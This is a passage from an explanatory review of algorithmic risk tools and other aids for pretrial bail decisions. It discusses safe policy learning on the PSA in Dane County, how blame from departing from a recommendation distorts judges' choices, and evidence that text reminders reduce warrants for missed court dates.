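Here c₁ is the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved, and c₂ is the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct. If c₂ is twice c₁, the rule recommends jail when more than a third of such released defendants commit misconduct. Court records contain the data for this calculation because judges released these people. The matching rule for recommending release requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which court records don't show because of the selective labels problem.

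Advice could concentrate on two groups of defendants whom judges in New York tended to misjudge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges there were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk defendants as risky when the charge was serious.

The rule is certain to help only if people accept advice at least as readily when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. There is reason to doubt that they do, since Green and Chen's participants relied no more on the tool's better estimates than on its worse ones. People in the hiring task also had a chart showing exactly how job and personality type determined which candidates were good, while judges have nothing like it.

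### Changing a tool without making it worse

A county that wants to adjust a tool it already uses may learn little from its records. The PSA, for example, flags everyone with four or more points on its violence scale, so the county cannot learn from its records how judges would treat these people if the PSA left out the flag, or what these people would then do.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, used the first year of data from the Dane County trial to look for improvements to the PSA that would be very unlikely to do harm. For cases where a new rule would give the same flag as the present one, their method uses the recorded outcomes. For the rest, it calculates a range of possible outcomes, assuming that the flag's effect changes only gradually from one point total to the next, and widens the range to allow for chance. It then scores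 each candidate rule by the worst end of its range and picks the rule with the best score. The present rule is always a candidate, so the method picks a new rule only if its worst case scores better than the present rule.

Suppose 6% of unflagged defendants with three points commit a violent crime, and each extra point raises the rate among unflagged defendants by at most 3 percentage points. Without a flag, the rate would then be at most 9% for people with four points and 12% for people with five. If 10% of flagged defendants with four points commit a violent crime, removing their flag would reduce violent crime. If the rate is 11% for flagged defendants with five points, removing their flag might add up to one violent crime for every 100 people. That risk is acceptable only to someone who thinks a violent crime is less than 100 times as bad as a flag.

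In symbols, let m(k) be the known rate at k points and λ the largest change allowed per point. The worst possible rate at j points is

min over k of [m(k) + λ|j − k|]

In Dane County, the researchers applied this reasoning to the difference in outcomes between cases with and without the PSA. The result depended on how bad they assumed a violent crime to be compared with a flag. If a crime was between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raised the threshold from four points to six, which would remove 95% of the flags. If it was more than 11 times as bad, the threshold stayed at four. When the method could change the points instead of the threshold, it gave less weight to past violent convictions, but it kept the original points if a crime was at least five times as bad as a flag.

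Most people would surely consider a violent crime more than 11 times as bad as a printed warning. A flag does harm mainly by leading the judge to demand cash, so Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis counting the harm of cash bail itself, and found no safe improvement. The PSA had changed decisions and outcomes so little that the researchers could not tell from the data which way a new rule would move them. The method also left the county's grid of recommendations unchanged, except when the researchers counted a violent crime as hardly worse than a recommendation for cash bail.

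The practical advice for Dane County was therefore to change nothing yet. That advice is still useful, because the same data seemed to support drastic changes when the researchers ignored the role of chance. "Safe" means only that a new rule is no worse than the present one by the chosen score. This guarantee depends on the assumption about gradual change, and the main results allow up to a 20% chance of error. A county could learn more by randomly varying the recommendation for borderline defendants, which would show directly how judges and defendants respond.

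### When departing from advice costs the judge something

Besides giving a judge information, a recommendation to detain may increase the blame the judge gets for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how the prospect of this extra blame affects decisions.

With c₁ and c₂ as before, a judge who cares only about the two harms releases a defendant if the risk p is low enough:

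p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Now let Δ be the extra cost to the judge of a release that goes wrong after the tool recommended jail. The judge then releases only if

p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2, the judge jails defendants whose risk is above 33%. If Δ is 2, a recommendation to detain lowers that limit to 20%. Suppose the tool recommends jail for 60 defendants, and the judge, after considering everything, including the advice, correctly puts their risk at 25%. The judge would have released all of them without the recommendation, but now jails them. This prevents 15 cases of misconduct, or 30 units of harm, but jails 45 people who would have behaved, which causes 45 units of harm. The judge would have done better without the advice, even though it was accurate.

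The same thing could happen with recommendations to release. Albright suspected that it did in Kentucky, where the legislature's advice may have protected lenient judges from blame. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the pull towards detention to be stronger, because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

They did not test the model on judges, but it fits the finding that judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, when blame would have hurt them most. However, judges there overrode more than half of such recommendations over the whole period, so for many of them the extra penalty cannot have been large.

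If the model is right, a tool should generally recommend detention less often than it would if judges faced no extra penalty for departing from its advice. It could also give a neutral "don't know" for defendants in the middle, or withhold middling scores, since a judge may read any high number as a recommendation. Withholding a score loses information, but for borderline defendants the loss can be smaller than the distortion it avoids. Rambachan and Ludwig's results also support giving no recommendation for defendants in the middle of the risk range, because they found no clear errors by New York judges there. If judges already see the full score, the model implies that a recommendation adds only distortion.

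That last conclusion assumes that the judge and the designer agree about how bad each kind of error is. In Kentucky they did not agree, since the legislature wanted judges to accept more risk, and the recommendation was meant to get them to do so.

### Explanations, uncertainty, feedback and discretion

An explanation can help only if people understand it. In the hiring experiment, everyone who received recommendations also saw how the program produced them, yet 376 of 961 people got at least one question about it wrong. The benefits of the better-designed advice were clearer among those who answered everything correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess see this as evidence that understanding is vital, but people who understood the program may have been more careful throughout. Randomly assigning who gets an explanation would be a fairer test.

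Real judges have used advice that came with reasons. In Dane County, the printout listed the criminal record behind each score. The trial had no group that received scores without the record, so it cannot show whether listing the record helped.

Telling people how reliable a tool is does not ensure they use it well. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants knew how accurate the program was and still gave it too little weight. A "don't know" message may be more useful than a general accuracy figure, since it shows the judge which cases depend most on their own judgement. In the hiring task, versions of the program that withheld some recommendations did better than ordinary predictive advice, but the version that always gave a recommendation and left out the engineers did at least as well as they did.

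Feedback after each case has worked poorly in experiments with laypeople. In Green and Chen's second experiment, it removed most of the benefit of advice because people read too much into single outcomes. A court could instead give each judge a yearly summary showing, for example, how many of the people they released at each risk score missed court. This would show the judge whether to trust the scores without inviting a reaction to one bad case, although it would leave out the people the judge had jailed.

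A court might also let judges who use advice well depart from it more freely, but the data from the mid-Atlantic city were too noisy to identify those judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to research from other fields in which workload and thinking style affected how people used automated advice, so the same judge may override advice less well on a busy day. They describe research on why judges differ in how they use advice as still at an early stage.

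### Help other than a risk score

All these designs are meant to improve the judge's decision about a given risk. Court-date reminders lower the risk itself, at least for people who would have forgotten to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2015 paper draws a similar distinction between using a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella and trying to change the weather.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, to receive automated text messages about their court dates or no such messages. Earlier studies of reminders had given mixed results. In a preprint of the Santa Clara study, Goel and co-authors (2023) reported that courts issued warrants for missed court dates against 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7%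 of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date fell from 6.2% to 4.8%. Reminders therefore prevented about one warrant for every 42 people who got them, and one jail stay for every 71. The messages cost a few cents per case, according to Stanford's *Simple Text Reminders Can Reduce Unnecessary Incarceration*.

Reminders reduced warrants by about 20%, not far below the 24.7% fall in missed court dates that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated by re-ranking defendants. The two figures measure different outcomes in different groups of defendants, so they do not show that the two approaches would work equally well. But the 20% reduction comes from an experiment with real defendants and did not require judges to change their decisions. Courts can also use reminders alongside a risk tool, and Boone County's policy already includes them among the conditions it recommends for some defendants.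 Reminders have no obvious effect on new crimes, however. A county that introduces them should also recheck its risk tool, because if missed court dates fall by a fifth, a tool fitted to older cases will overstate the risk of missing court by about a quarter.

Other proposals would help court staff cope with information. Chohlas-Wood, who once directed analytics at the New York City Police Department, argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) that reforms often stall partly because they impose "information burdens". Already overloaded staff have to examine each case more closely and consider alternatives to the usual response, and the city cannot afford to hire enough people to do this.

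Judges in bail hearings may also have only minutes to read a file. A language model could summarise police reports and past cases, and the summary might show that a defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that language models might also use such unstructured records to predict behaviour, though this would raise new questions about whether the measurements are valid. The closest test with sitting judges, the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, did not test summaries for bail decisions. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, and a judge with no time to read the file is unlikely to notice.

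A simpler change would be to edit the report judges already receive. A court could move warnings from pretrial staff to the top and leave out details that predict little, such as a missing telephone. The gain would probably be small, because such details explained almost none of the difference between stronger and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city. But the change would cost very little, and a court could test it by randomly giving judges the old or new version.
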